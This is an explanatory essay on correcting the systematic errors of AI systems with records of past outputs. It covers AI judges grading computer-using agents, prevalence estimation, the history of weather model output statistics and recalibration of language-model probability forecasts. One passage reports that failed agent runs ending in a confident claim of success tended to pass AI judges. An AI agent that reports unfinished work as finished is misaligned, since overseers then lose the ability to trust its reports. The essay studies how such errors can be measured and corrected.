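# Can Users Learn and Correct the Systematic Errors of AI Systems?

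## Systematic errors and what a user can do about them

Postprocessing an AI system's outputs means correcting them with a rule learned from its past outputs and the truth about those cases, without changing the system itself. Weather services do this with model output statistics, a technique that the meteorologists Glahn and Lowry defined in 1972. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, describes it as relating a weather model's forecasts statistically to what observers later measured. Similarly, people who use AI systems to forecast, grade or label usually cannot retrain the model, but they can record its outputs and compare them with the correct answers.

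Computer-using agents are AI systems that operate a browser or a desktop on a person's behalf. Because human grading is slow, developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that decide whether each run achieved its task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 runs that three people had each graded independently. Across the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails three to one, and every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as finished. The judges relied far more on the agent's written account of its actions than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a confident claim of success tended to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, passed 97.5% of the successful runs but correctly failed only 80.3% of the unsuccessful ones. Those rates imply that it passed about 53% of all runs, when 43% had succeeded.

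That surplus of passes is a systematic error, or bias, which recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so a user can predict it from past cases. Bias in this sense covers far more than social or demographic bias. The judges also made random errors, which a user can't predict from anything they can observe. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same runs, with the usual randomness in how a language model picks its words, 6 to 9% of the verdicts flipped while overall accuracy stayed stable.

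Both definitions follow those of JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, except that here an error counts as systematic only if the user can predict it from what they can see. For JCGM, an error is systematic if it stays constant or varies predictably when the measurement is repeated. A judge that misgrades the same run every time makes a systematic error by that test. But if nothing visible to the user distinguishes that run from a hundred others, the user cannot predict the error and can correct it no better than a random one. How much of the error is systematic therefore depends in part on what the user records.

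Asking again, or asking several judges and taking a vote, helps only with random error, because voting can't remove an error that all the votes share. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point because the judges failed on the same hard runs, and it cost several times as much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries built from a single Qwen3 model, where independent votes would give zero.

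### What the user holds

Users here include deployers, analysts and overseers. One deployer is the image-sharing company Pinterest, which has an AI model label a daily sample of posts so that it can estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Analysts include social scientists who have a language model label thousands of comments or job advertisements. Overseers must decide from the outside how far to trust an AI grader or forecaster.

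All of them see the system's outputs, and none can change its weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training. Some also see a probability attached to each output. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that the standard statistical methods assume access to the model's scores, which a restricted interface may withhold. All of them have limited resources for finding out which outputs are correct. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours grading the 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes a run. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours to grade the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs.

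What the user can build from these materials is a paired record, meaning past outputs of one system matched with the true answers or outcomes. Write x for a case, f(x) for the system's output on it, z for any context the user can observe (the platform, the date, the length of the run) and y for the true answer. The paired record is then a list of triples (f(x), z, y), and a correction is an estimate, fitted to that list, of

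E[y | f(x), z],

the average true answer among cases that had this output in this context. With a numerical output the estimate might be a regression line. With a pass-or-fail judge it is a small table. Sonnet 4.6 passed 543 of the 1,019 runs, and 429 of those had succeeded, so the corrected reading of a "pass" is a 79% chance of success. The corrected reading of a "fail" is about 2%.

The context z can matter a lot. Sun and colleagues set apart 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the human graders had disagreed. A pass from Sonnet 4.6 was right only 42% of the time on these runs and 98% of the time on the rest, so the single figure of 79% is much too high for the first group and much too low for the second. A user does not know in advance which runs would divide a panel of human graders, but could use visible features instead, such as length, since failed runs were markedly longer, or platform,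 since Windows runs were the hardest to judge. But each feature added to z splits the record into smaller groups. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists who specialise in checking forecasts, describes the same tension between pooling all cases, which can hide how performance varies, and using subsets, which need enough cases each to give trustworthy results.

### Three conditions

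A correction rule fitted to old cases works on new ones only if the user has true answers for a representative sample, the errors repeat, and the system stays the same.

The answers used to check an AI system need not be perfect. Meteorologists mostly ignore the errors in their own observations, and JWGFVR considers this tolerable where those errors are much smaller than the forecast's. A representative set of cases is harder to get. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest estimate the AI labeler's error rates on cases drawn by the same probability design as the main sample. They do this because error rates may vary with how risky a post is or how many people see it, in which case a validation set assembled for convenience would misstate them.

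A judge with fixed error rates can overstate the accuracy of some systems and understate that of others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates the accuracy of any system above that. A user who measured how much this judge overstates weak systems and subtracted that amount from a strong system's score would make the score less accurate, because it was already too low.

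A representative sample can also contain too few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) considers job postings of which 13% have some feature, and an AI labeler that misses 55% of those. A random check of 250 postings would find only about 18 misses, and the precision of the whole correction depends on them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case, involving a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalog. For one catalog, an error rate was estimated from just three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

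The assumption that errors repeat needs testing, because it can fail badly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) looks at how AI labelers distort patterns in online conversation, such as the change in toxicity from one level of replies to the next. The study simulated a standard correction for the labelers' error rates, using 2,000 human-checked labels each time. The correction moved the result further from the truth in 56% of 441 combinations of labeler, population and pattern. This is probably because the labelers err at different rates at different points in a conversation, so an overall rate describes no part of it well. Jain and colleagues' correction worked, but they concede that it too relies on a strong assumption, which is that a judge's error rates do not vary much with the model it is grading.

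Users have the least control over the requirement that the system stay the same, because vendors replace models on their own schedule. NOAA lists this requirement among the limitations of model output statistics, which need new equations and a new sample when the weather model changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that swapping the order of two answers reversed 32% of verdicts when the AI judge was a small Qwen3 model, but only 12 to 15% when it was a MiniMax model. A correction for order effects learned on the Qwen3 model would be far too large for the MiniMax models.

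### One output or an average

Users want corrections for two purposes, which require different methods. A doctor with one AI-read scan, or a developer deciding whether to keep one run as training data, needs the best reading of that single output. Pinterest needs to know what fraction of yesterday's views went to bad content. Researchers treat estimating such fractions as a separate task. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition on this task, explains that classifying every item and counting the results usually gives a poor estimate, and a worse one the more the new items differ from those the classifier was trained on.

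A user who needs an average can correct it without correcting individual labels, by subtracting the average error measured on a checked sample. Suppose a judge with Sonnet 4.6's error rates grades 10,000 new runs and passes 53% of them. The user picks 200 at random and has people grade them. The judge passed 106 of the 200, but the people find that 86 succeeded, because 22 of the passes and 2 of the fails were wrong. The judge's pass rate on the sample is ten points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 43%. The margin of error is about five points, compared with about seven from the human grades alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) generalizes this method and gives valid confidence intervals for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities.

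The corrected average is sound, but about 1,200 of the 10,000 verdicts are still wrong, and the user does not know which ones. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in a total, but the individual verdicts remain wrong. On about 200 items, the catalog judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so its reported rate was only four points off even though it misjudged 12% of the items.

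*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that imitate particular survey respondents. In an extreme case, if the imitated answers were shuffled at random among the respondents, the average would be exactly as good as before, but no answer would carry any information about its own respondent. The imitated answers can also all be too high by a similar amount and still rank the respondents correctly. Human-checked answers can remove such a shift, but Wang and colleagues stress that such answers cannot supply information about individuals that the outputs never contained.

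### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecasters use the word "calibration" for agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an early example, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 US Weather Bureau rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. When the forecaster gave a chance of rain of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. A reader can make the same correction by treating this forecaster's "90%" as 50%. Correcting probabilities to restore calibration is called recalibration.

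Discrimination is how well the outputs separate cases that turn out differently. Suppose two forecasters predict the chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on three of them. The first says 30% every morning. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the days, but has no discrimination. The second says 60% before each rainy day and 50% before each dry one. These probabilities are poorly calibrated, but they discriminate perfectly, and anyone with a record of the forecasts and outcomes could learn to read 60% as "rain" and 50% as "dry".

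The Brier score puts a single number on such forecasts. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. For the constant forecaster it is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. For the other it is (3 × 0.4² + 7 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.223, slightly worse. After correction the second forecaster's score drops to zero, while the first one's stays at 0.21 whatever one does to it. A raw score thus says little about how much a correction could achieve; the score mixes calibration with discrimination, and later work split it into components. (Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. The ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale.)

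### What a test of a correction has to measure

Corrections can remove a lot of error. Jain and colleagues used AI judges to estimate what share of each language model's feedback on student programs was valid. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points, and a correction fitted to a small human-graded set reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. But raw output is easy to improve on. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), replacing guesswork with real answers from a quarter of the human sample halved the typical error in the predicted effects on individuals, from 0.224 to 0.112. The gain over a human sample of the same size with no AI predictions was small, so most of the improvement came from the human answers.

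The number of checked cases a correction needs also varies. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones needs about 200 checked cases before the interval around the corrected accuracy is narrower than ten percentage points. The user has to check cases again whenever the system changes enough to make the old record misleading. A correction should therefore be judged by how much error it removes on cases not used to fit it, how long that gain lasts, and how many checked cases it takes to achieve and maintain it. The gain should be measured against both the raw outputs and the results of using the checked cases alone.

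## How weather forecasters correct their models

Weather services have used regression to correct their models since 1968. A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of physics to compute how the air at each grid point will change. Its raw output predicts the weather at a particular station poorly. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, attributes this to the models' biases, their crude terrain and their poor representation of local influences. The main US model of the late 1960s had grid points about 340 km apart. It also forecast little beyond winds, moisture and the heights of pressure levels, so weather services had to use regression to estimate quantities such as the day's maximum temperature.

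### From an archive to an equation

To build model output statistics (MOS), developers save the model's forecasts every day and match each one with what the station measured at the time the forecast was for. They fit separate equations for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast is) because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. They usually also fit separate equations for the warm and cool halves of the year.

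Each case comes with many candidate predictors. As Dallavalle recounts in *Post-processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, the US developers offered the regression the model's forecasts of humidity, temperature and wind near the station, the latest observation there, and the sine and cosine of the day of the year. A procedure called forward screening chooses among them. It picks the predictor that on its own accounts for most of the variation in the observed weather, then adds whichever one improves the fit most, and stops when the equation reaches a set length or no candidate adds enough. In tests for temperature and rain, 10 to 12 terms worked best. The result has the form

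Y = a0 + a1X1 + a2X2 + ... + akXk,

where Y is the estimate of what the station will measure, the Xs are the chosen predictors, and the coefficients a0 to ak are the ones that make the mean squared error over the archive as small as possible. To correct a new forecast, a computer puts the new values of the predictors into the equation. This is an estimate of E[y | f(x), z], the average true answer for a given output and context, with the model's variables as f(x) and the season, lead time and latest observation as z.

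An invented example with one predictor shows why a regression line can do better than subtracting the average error. Suppose a model forecasts 0, 10 and 20 degrees on three days, and the station measures −3, 9 and 21. The forecasts are 3 degrees too warm, 1 degree too warm and 1 degree too cold, an average of 1 degree too warm.

| Raw forecast (x) | Observed | Raw forecast minus 1 | −3 + 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
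| 0 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 21 | 19 | 21 |

Subtracting 1 degree makes the warmest forecast worse, since 20 was already too low. The error changes sign over the range, and a straight-line correction can account for that. The slope is the sum of the products of the forecasts' and observations' deviations from their averages, divided by the sum of the forecasts' squared deviations, which gives 240/200 = 1.2. The line must pass through the two averages, 10 and 9, so the constant is 9 − 1.2 × 10 = −3. A new forecast of 5 degrees then becomes 3, and a forecast of 15 stays at 15. Real observations scatter around such a line, and three cases would be far too few to tell a real slope from chance.

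At long lead times the regression slope falls below 1. In the extreme case, the forecasts are unrelated to the weather but still vary as much as it does, with variance σ². Because forecast and weather vary independently, the raw forecast's mean squared error is 2σ² plus the square of its bias. Regression gives a slope of zero, so the corrected forecast is the seasonal average every day, and its mean squared error is σ². The correction removes at least half of the squared error without extracting any information from the model.

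Pulling forecasts towards the average can make forecasts of extremes too rare. The early US wind equations forecast too few strong winds, the winds that mattered most to pilots and the public. From 1975 the developers stretched the corrected speeds away from their average, which produced more strong-wind forecasts with little change in the typical error. They had also found that correcting the eastward and northward parts of the wind separately, and then combining them, gave speeds that were too low on average, so they fitted another equation to speed itself.

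Dallavalle reports that the developers considered about 200 cases per station, slightly more than one six-month season of daily forecasts, enough to give each station its own wind equation. For rain, they had too few cases at each station, so they pooled stations, at first fitting a single equation to 80 of them. For the national product, they grouped stations into regions where rain was about equally frequent when the model forecast high humidity, and they made the regions smaller as more seasons of data came in. Kalnay advises having far more cases than predictors and testing each equation on cases not used to fit it, for example by repeating the fit ten times and setting aside a different tenth of the record each time.

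### Turning the regression into a chance of rain

The same regression yields a probability if the developers code the outcome as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, because the average of a column of ones and zeros is the share of ones. Suppose the model forecast high humidity on 40 of 100 days and it rained on 24 of them, while it rained on only 6 of the other 60. With a predictor X that is 1 when the forecast humidity is high and 0 otherwise, least squares gives

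P = 0.1 + 0.5X,

or a 60% chance of rain after a humid forecast and 10% after a dry one. The weather model itself never stated a probability. The record of its past forecasts supplied one.

The first US rain equations used only yes-or-no predictors of this kind. A straight-line equation with several of them can give a probability below 0 or above 1. If two more predictors add 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the three together give a probability of 1.1. In 1972 the developers switched to an S-shaped curve for the chance that precipitation would be frozen. The curve, P = 1/(1 + exp(a + bX)), always stays between 0 and 1.

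Users often want a category instead of a probability, but converting probabilities into categories can introduce a new systematic error. When the developers forecast the most probable category of cloud cover, they predicted clear and overcast skies too often and the two middle categories too rarely. To correct this in the first version, they multiplied the four probabilities, from clear to overcast, by 0.84, 1.20, 1.04 and 0.94 before picking the largest, so they forecast the middle categories more often.

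### Perfect prog

An older method, "perfect prog" (for perfect prognosis), fits its equations to observed weather alone. For example, an equation might relate the temperature at a station to the observed state of the upper air at about the same time. Forecasters then put the model's forecast of the upper air into the equation as if it were perfect. The equation captures how local weather depends on the larger pattern, but not the model's bias. In the three-day example, if the observed temperature at the grid point always equalled the station's, perfect prog would give the line y = x and leave the forecast of 0 unchanged on the day when the station measured −3.

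William Klein, the meteorologist who championed perfect prog, tested an early version on winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley in 1948. According to Glahn's *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, it predicted the right rainfall category about two-thirds of the time when Klein used the weather maps that were later observed. With maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right only about a quarter of the time and did worse than an official forecaster's judgement.

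Perfect prog has the advantage that it needs no archive of a particular model's forecasts, so a service can replace the model and keep the equations. The US service did this in March 1970 with Klein's temperature equations. The forecasts improved until they were about as accurate as the ones forecasters made by hand, and replaced them on 1 April. But *The Early Years* reports that MOS did better in extensive tests, and MOS temperature forecasts replaced the perfect prog forecasts in August 1973.

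### The first products and the founders' condition

Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US Weather Bureau presented MOS at a conference in 1968. That June, the bureau began sending its field offices wind forecasts from a three-term equation. Its first MOS forecasts of the probability of rain followed in February 1969 for the eastern United States, and a version for the 48 contiguous states followed in January 1972. The paper that defined the method came out in December 1972.

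In their 1968 presentation, Glahn and Lowry stated the main condition for the technique to be useful: "the numerical model should have undergone little change" while the sample was collected, and it should still be essentially the same when forecasters apply the equations. That condition failed in late October 1969, when the national centre changed how its model handled moisture. The model's humidity and rainfall forecasts became too dry over the eastern states, so the rain equations, which had been fitted to the earlier version, gave probabilities that were too low.

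The developers replaced the equations on 5 December with ones that used no variables from the altered model. These fitted the observations less well and produced a narrower range of probabilities, so removing the new bias left the forecasts somewhat less able to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The model's variables returned to the equations in September 1970. Glahn and Lowry's 1972 paper called samples of model output "a perishable commodity", and the developers left the 1970 data out when they next fitted the summer equations.

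Kalnay points out that MOS works best when the forecast model is frozen, but that long-term gains in forecasting have come mostly from better models. Weather services have therefore had to find ways to handle model changes, such as continually updating the MOS equations and rerunning a new model on past dates.

### How much MOS improves a forecast

Kalnay compares one-day temperature forecasts for eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw forecasts had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.36 degrees Celsius. MOS, with more than ten predictors and several years of data, reduced it to 2.29. A regression on the model's temperature alone, like the line in the example above, reduced it to 2.67, although that figure understates its error because the regression was tested on the same cases used to fit it. Even so, the simplest correction apparently achieved most of the improvement.

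A modern model can be just as far off at a particular site. *Vernier* (2026) tested MOS on the US service's high-resolution physics model, using stations with observations from 2017 to 2025 and forecasts from 2026. Equations for each station lowered the average error in wind speed from 1.91 metres per second to about 0.7. The correction works well because a site's shelter or exposure changes the wind by a roughly constant factor, which forecasters can estimate accurately from years of records.

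Errors that occur only in certain weather patterns are harder to correct. NOAA lists them among the things MOS does not correct, along with events on scales too small for the model to capture. If a model is too warm only under one type of cloud, and the equation has no variable that identifies that cloud, the equation applies a small adjustment every day.

The early results against human forecasters were mixed. The first maximum-temperature equations were less accurate than the official forecasts. The national rain probabilities were tested for a year before their introduction, using the Brier score relative to local climate. They scored better than forecasters at the national centre and about as well as local forecasters except in the first forecast period. The centre stopped preparing its rain chart by hand.

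In the three decades of temperature verification that Kalnay presents, local forecasters remained more accurate than MOS, which was much better than the raw model. But these forecasters used MOS as a first guess, so their lead shows what a person can add to MOS, but not whether an unaided person would have beaten it. Averaging the MOS forecasts from two or more models narrowed that lead further. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that such averages had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests.

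### When the weather model is itself an AI

AI weather models predict how the atmosphere will change from one time step to the next by applying patterns learned from decades of reconstructed past weather, rather than by solving the equations of physics. Once trained, they can produce a forecast in minutes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs one, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS.

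These models have systematic errors too. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of AI and physics-based models, found that both groups had temperature biases of similar size a few kilometres above the ground. The bias stayed steady through the forecast in most of the physics models, but most of the AI models drifted colder. This drift makes it even more important to correct each lead time separately.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology tested whether its existing correction software, IMPROVER, would work unchanged on the AIFS. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, ran about 16 weeks of temperature, dew point and wind forecasts through it and compared the results with measurements at 569 stations. The software removes the average error of the previous 30 days for each grid point and lead time, then recalibrates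 the probabilities using past forecasts sorted into seven bins. The correction improved the AIFS about as much as it improved ECMWF's physics-based models. In some cases, a corrected forecast was as accurate as a raw one issued more than a day later.

Some of that gain came from a fixed rule IMPROVER uses to adjust temperatures for the height of the ground, rather than from learning past errors. Some bias also remained. The software corrected forecasts towards a gridded estimate of the weather, which is itself biased relative to the stations. A correction moves forecasts towards whatever reference the user chooses, including that reference's errors.

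A model with an average bias near zero can still have errors to correct, because opposite errors at different stations can cancel in the average. Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad (2023) tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather at 183 Norwegian stations and found that its temperature forecasts were almost unbiased on average across the stations. Yet a neural network that could adjust the forecasts differently for each station, fitted on 2021 data and tested on 2022 data, cut the forecast errors of Pangu-Weather and the ECMWF models by up to about half.

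Many forecasts now come as an ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The spread is often too small, so the correction has to widen it as well as shift the average. For temperature, the ensemble version of MOS assumes a bell curve with

mean = a0 + a1 × (ensemble average), variance = b0 + b1 × (ensemble variance).

In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) fitted these four numbers at each of their British sites to a single month of AIFS temperature forecasts and tested them on the next three months. The forecasts improved at every lead time, by about as much as those of a physics-based ensemble did.

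The largest of these tests covers wind speed at 9,246 stations around the world. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, corrected the AIFS and IFS ensembles with equations that they refitted daily to the previous 60 days. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible wind speed. Their baseline used each station's 50 most recent observations, with no weather model. Both raw ensembles did worse than this baseline at every lead time. After correction, both clearly beat it up to day 11. Beyond that, a corrected forecast might be much better than the raw one but only slightly better than the station's own record.

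Correction also removed most of the difference between the two systems. The raw AIFS scored about 4% worse than the raw IFS, perhaps partly because its grid is coarser. After both were corrected with the ensemble version of MOS, the IFS kept a statistically significant lead only for the first four days and on day 15. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) similarly found that, for rainfall in Africa, GraphCast, an older Google DeepMind model, came almost level with a newer one once both had been corrected. A ranking of raw systems may therefore be a poor guide for a user who intends to correct them. However, the African study corrected each grid point separately, which does not restore the pattern of rain across neighbouring places. Someone managing a river basin needs that pattern, because floods depend on how much rain falls over the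 whole area at once.

An AI model and a physics model do not necessarily make independent errors. ECMWF trained its AI model, the AIFS, on a weather archive it had produced with its physics model, the IFS. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that averaging AIFS and IFS forecasts helped less than averaging either with forecasts from the British Met Office's separately developed model.

Some developers now train AI models directly on station measurements. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) has an output trained this way, which its developers tested at stations absent from the training data. This training makes some of the corrections that MOS would otherwise apply to the model's output, so users may have less to correct. Per-station MOS is still a strong baseline at stations with long records. *Vernier* also learns from station measurements, and its developers compared it with MOS to check that it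 had learned more than each site's usual error, which a much simpler method could correct.

### Why weather is a favourable case

Forecasters can check their forecasts against the observed weather every day with almost no extra effort, whereas people spent hundreds of hours grading the agent runs in *OSReward*. Two months of daily forecasts at 9,246 stations give over half a million pairs of forecasts and observations for each lead time. Even so, Kocsis and Baran found that their equations were unstable for forecasts beyond ten days when they used 30 days of data.

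Weather outcomes are also objective. Two people reading a thermometer will rarely disagree about whether it was above freezing, and the reading does not depend on the model's forecast. People grading an essay or an AI agent's work can disagree about what counts as success, and a grader who sees the AI's verdict first may be swayed by it.

Each case is more useful when the output is a number. If a model is 3 degrees too warm when it forecasts 0 and 1 degree too warm when it forecasts 10, a regression can estimate the error at 5 even if the model has never forecast 5. A pass-or-fail verdict has only two values, and a written answer has to be turned into numbers before a regression can use it.

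Finally, a forecaster's corrections do not change the weather model's errors, and the published probability of rain does not affect whether it rains. But a company may retrain an AI system on its users' reactions, and people who know how an AI judge's scores will be adjusted may change what they submit to it.

Weather models have never stayed the same for long. The AIFS ensemble that Kocsis and Baran corrected went into operation on 1 July 2025, and ECMWF replaced both it and the version of the IFS they had used on 12 May 2026.

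## Correcting the probabilities an AI states

A language model can give a probability that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, and a month later anyone can check the outcome. Users can therefore keep a record of forecasts and outcomes, as a weather service does. Their record grows much more slowly because many questions take months to resolve, and it may hold only hundreds or thousands of cases. The usual corrections are therefore simpler than MOS equations with a dozen predictors, and many have only one or two adjustable numbers. They also work on a model's stated confidence that an answer or a piece of code is correct, provided someone can check a sample.

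### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and extremizing

Platt scaling works on the log-odds of a probability. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of those odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a, adds b and converts the result back into a probability:

p' = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

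This is the S-shaped curve that weather developers used for frozen precipitation, with the logit in place of a weather variable.

Suppose a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0. A stated 70% has a logit of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, and the sigmoid of 1.47 is 0.81, so the corrected forecast is 81%. A slope below 1 instead pulls every forecast towards 50%.

| Stated | Corrected with a = √3 | Corrected with a = 0.5 |
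|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% |

A slope above 1 therefore corrects hedging, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. The constant b moves all forecasts in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, 70% becomes 59% and 30% becomes 21%, which would suit a forecaster who expects too many events to happen. Machine-learning researchers call the version without b "temperature scaling".

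To fit a and b, the user picks the values that minimize the log loss on the paired record. The log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the corrected forecast gave to what happened. Fitting two numbers takes little data, but a very small record can still leave large errors. If about half the events happen, the standard error of b is roughly 2/√n for n cases. With 16 cases, the standard error is 0.5, enough to move a forecast of 50% to 62% by chance alone. With 400 cases, it is 0.1, enough to move 50% to 52.5%.

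Isotonic regression fits the step function with the smallest squared error on the record of past forecasts and outcomes. It requires only that a higher stated probability never leads to a lower corrected one, so the curve doesn't have to be S-shaped. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% fifty times each, and the events happened 10%, 50%, 30% and 90% of the time. The two middle frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and assigns both their joint frequency of 40%. The corrected values are 10%, 40%, 40% and 90%. This method can fit an error of almost any shape, but it estimates each step only from the cases in that step. A step with 25 cases can have a standard error of ten percentage points, and if all the events in the top step happened, the corrected forecast there is 100%.

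Extremizing means pushing forecasts away from 50%. The log-odds version averages the logits of several forecasts of the same event and multiplies the average by a number d above 1. Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have an average logit of 0.88, and with d = √3 the result is 82%. For a single forecast, this is Platt scaling with a = d and b = 0. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) proves that for several forecasts it is equivalent to Platt scaling of their geometric mean. Extremizing with a fixed d requires no record of past forecasts, only a good reason to believe that the forecasts are too close to 50%.

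That belief has to be fairly strong. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if events of that kind happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 72% of the time, the original forecast was slightly too low, but the correction still makes the expected score worse.

### A forecaster that hedges

Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at the investment firm Bridgewater, mainly with OpenAI's o3 model. Several copies of the model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. Another copy looks for points on which they differ, searches again to settle them and produces a combined forecast. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling to this forecast.

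Alur and colleagues added that step because they found that language models hedge towards 50%, which they suspect results from training on human ratings. In one of their examples, the model forecast whether a swimmer's world record would stand for another month. It reasoned that the record had more than a 99% chance of lasting any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Their other example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, after noting that it had risen in about 61% of past months. The index rose, but 60% may have been a fair forecast. Multiplying both logits by √3 raises the first forecast to 99.8% and the second to 67%, because a single slope applies to every forecast, including those where the evidence supports the model's caution.

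The developers compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions. They took the fixed value of √3 from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. When they fitted a correction on the same benchmark, they left out each question in turn so that no question influenced its own correction. The other benchmark was an older collection of forecasting questions. The figures are Brier scores.

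| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The best correction reduced the score by only about 6% from its uncorrected value of 0.1140. Fitting the curve to the benchmark was hardly better than using the fixed value. When the developers fitted the curve on other questions, Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression about a seventh. Isotonic regression's greater flexibility was a disadvantage here, at least with a record of this size.

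Most of the improvement came from forecasts that began between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% had little room to improve. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% lowers that question's Brier score by only 0.000024.

The correction also changed how the system compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They scored 0.1110 on these questions, slightly better than the system's uncorrected 0.1140 and slightly worse than its corrected 0.1076, although this last difference was not statistically significant. To make the comparison fair, Alur and colleagues corrected the superforecasters' forecasts too. These did best with a slope of 1.72, almost exactly √3, but still scored slightly worse than the corrected system.

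So the human forecasts were also too moderate. They were medians across several people, and medians and averages tend to be too moderate when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. The AIA system also combines several forecasts, so some of its hedging may come from the combining rather than from how the model was trained. The system's own best slope was 2.27, which would turn 70% into 87%. The developers kept √3 to avoid fitting the correction too closely to one benchmark.

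### Forecasters that are too sure

A slope that suits timid forecasts will usually make overconfident ones worse. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and two sizes of Qwen3 were overconfident, giving probabilities that were too extreme when asked once. They tested several corrections on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,917 questions that had resolved in the preceding months.

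Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, is a small language model that reads the question and the original forecast. It produces a distribution over possible probabilities, and the mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast. They trained it on 7,824 older questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The table gives Brier scores.

| Model | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli |
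|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.137 |

Every correction helped every model, and the weakest model gained the most. The two older methods achieved most of the improvement, though they are much simpler. Isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on the Qwen models, perhaps partly because Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling's linear function to the stated probability instead of its logit, which gives a differently shaped curve.

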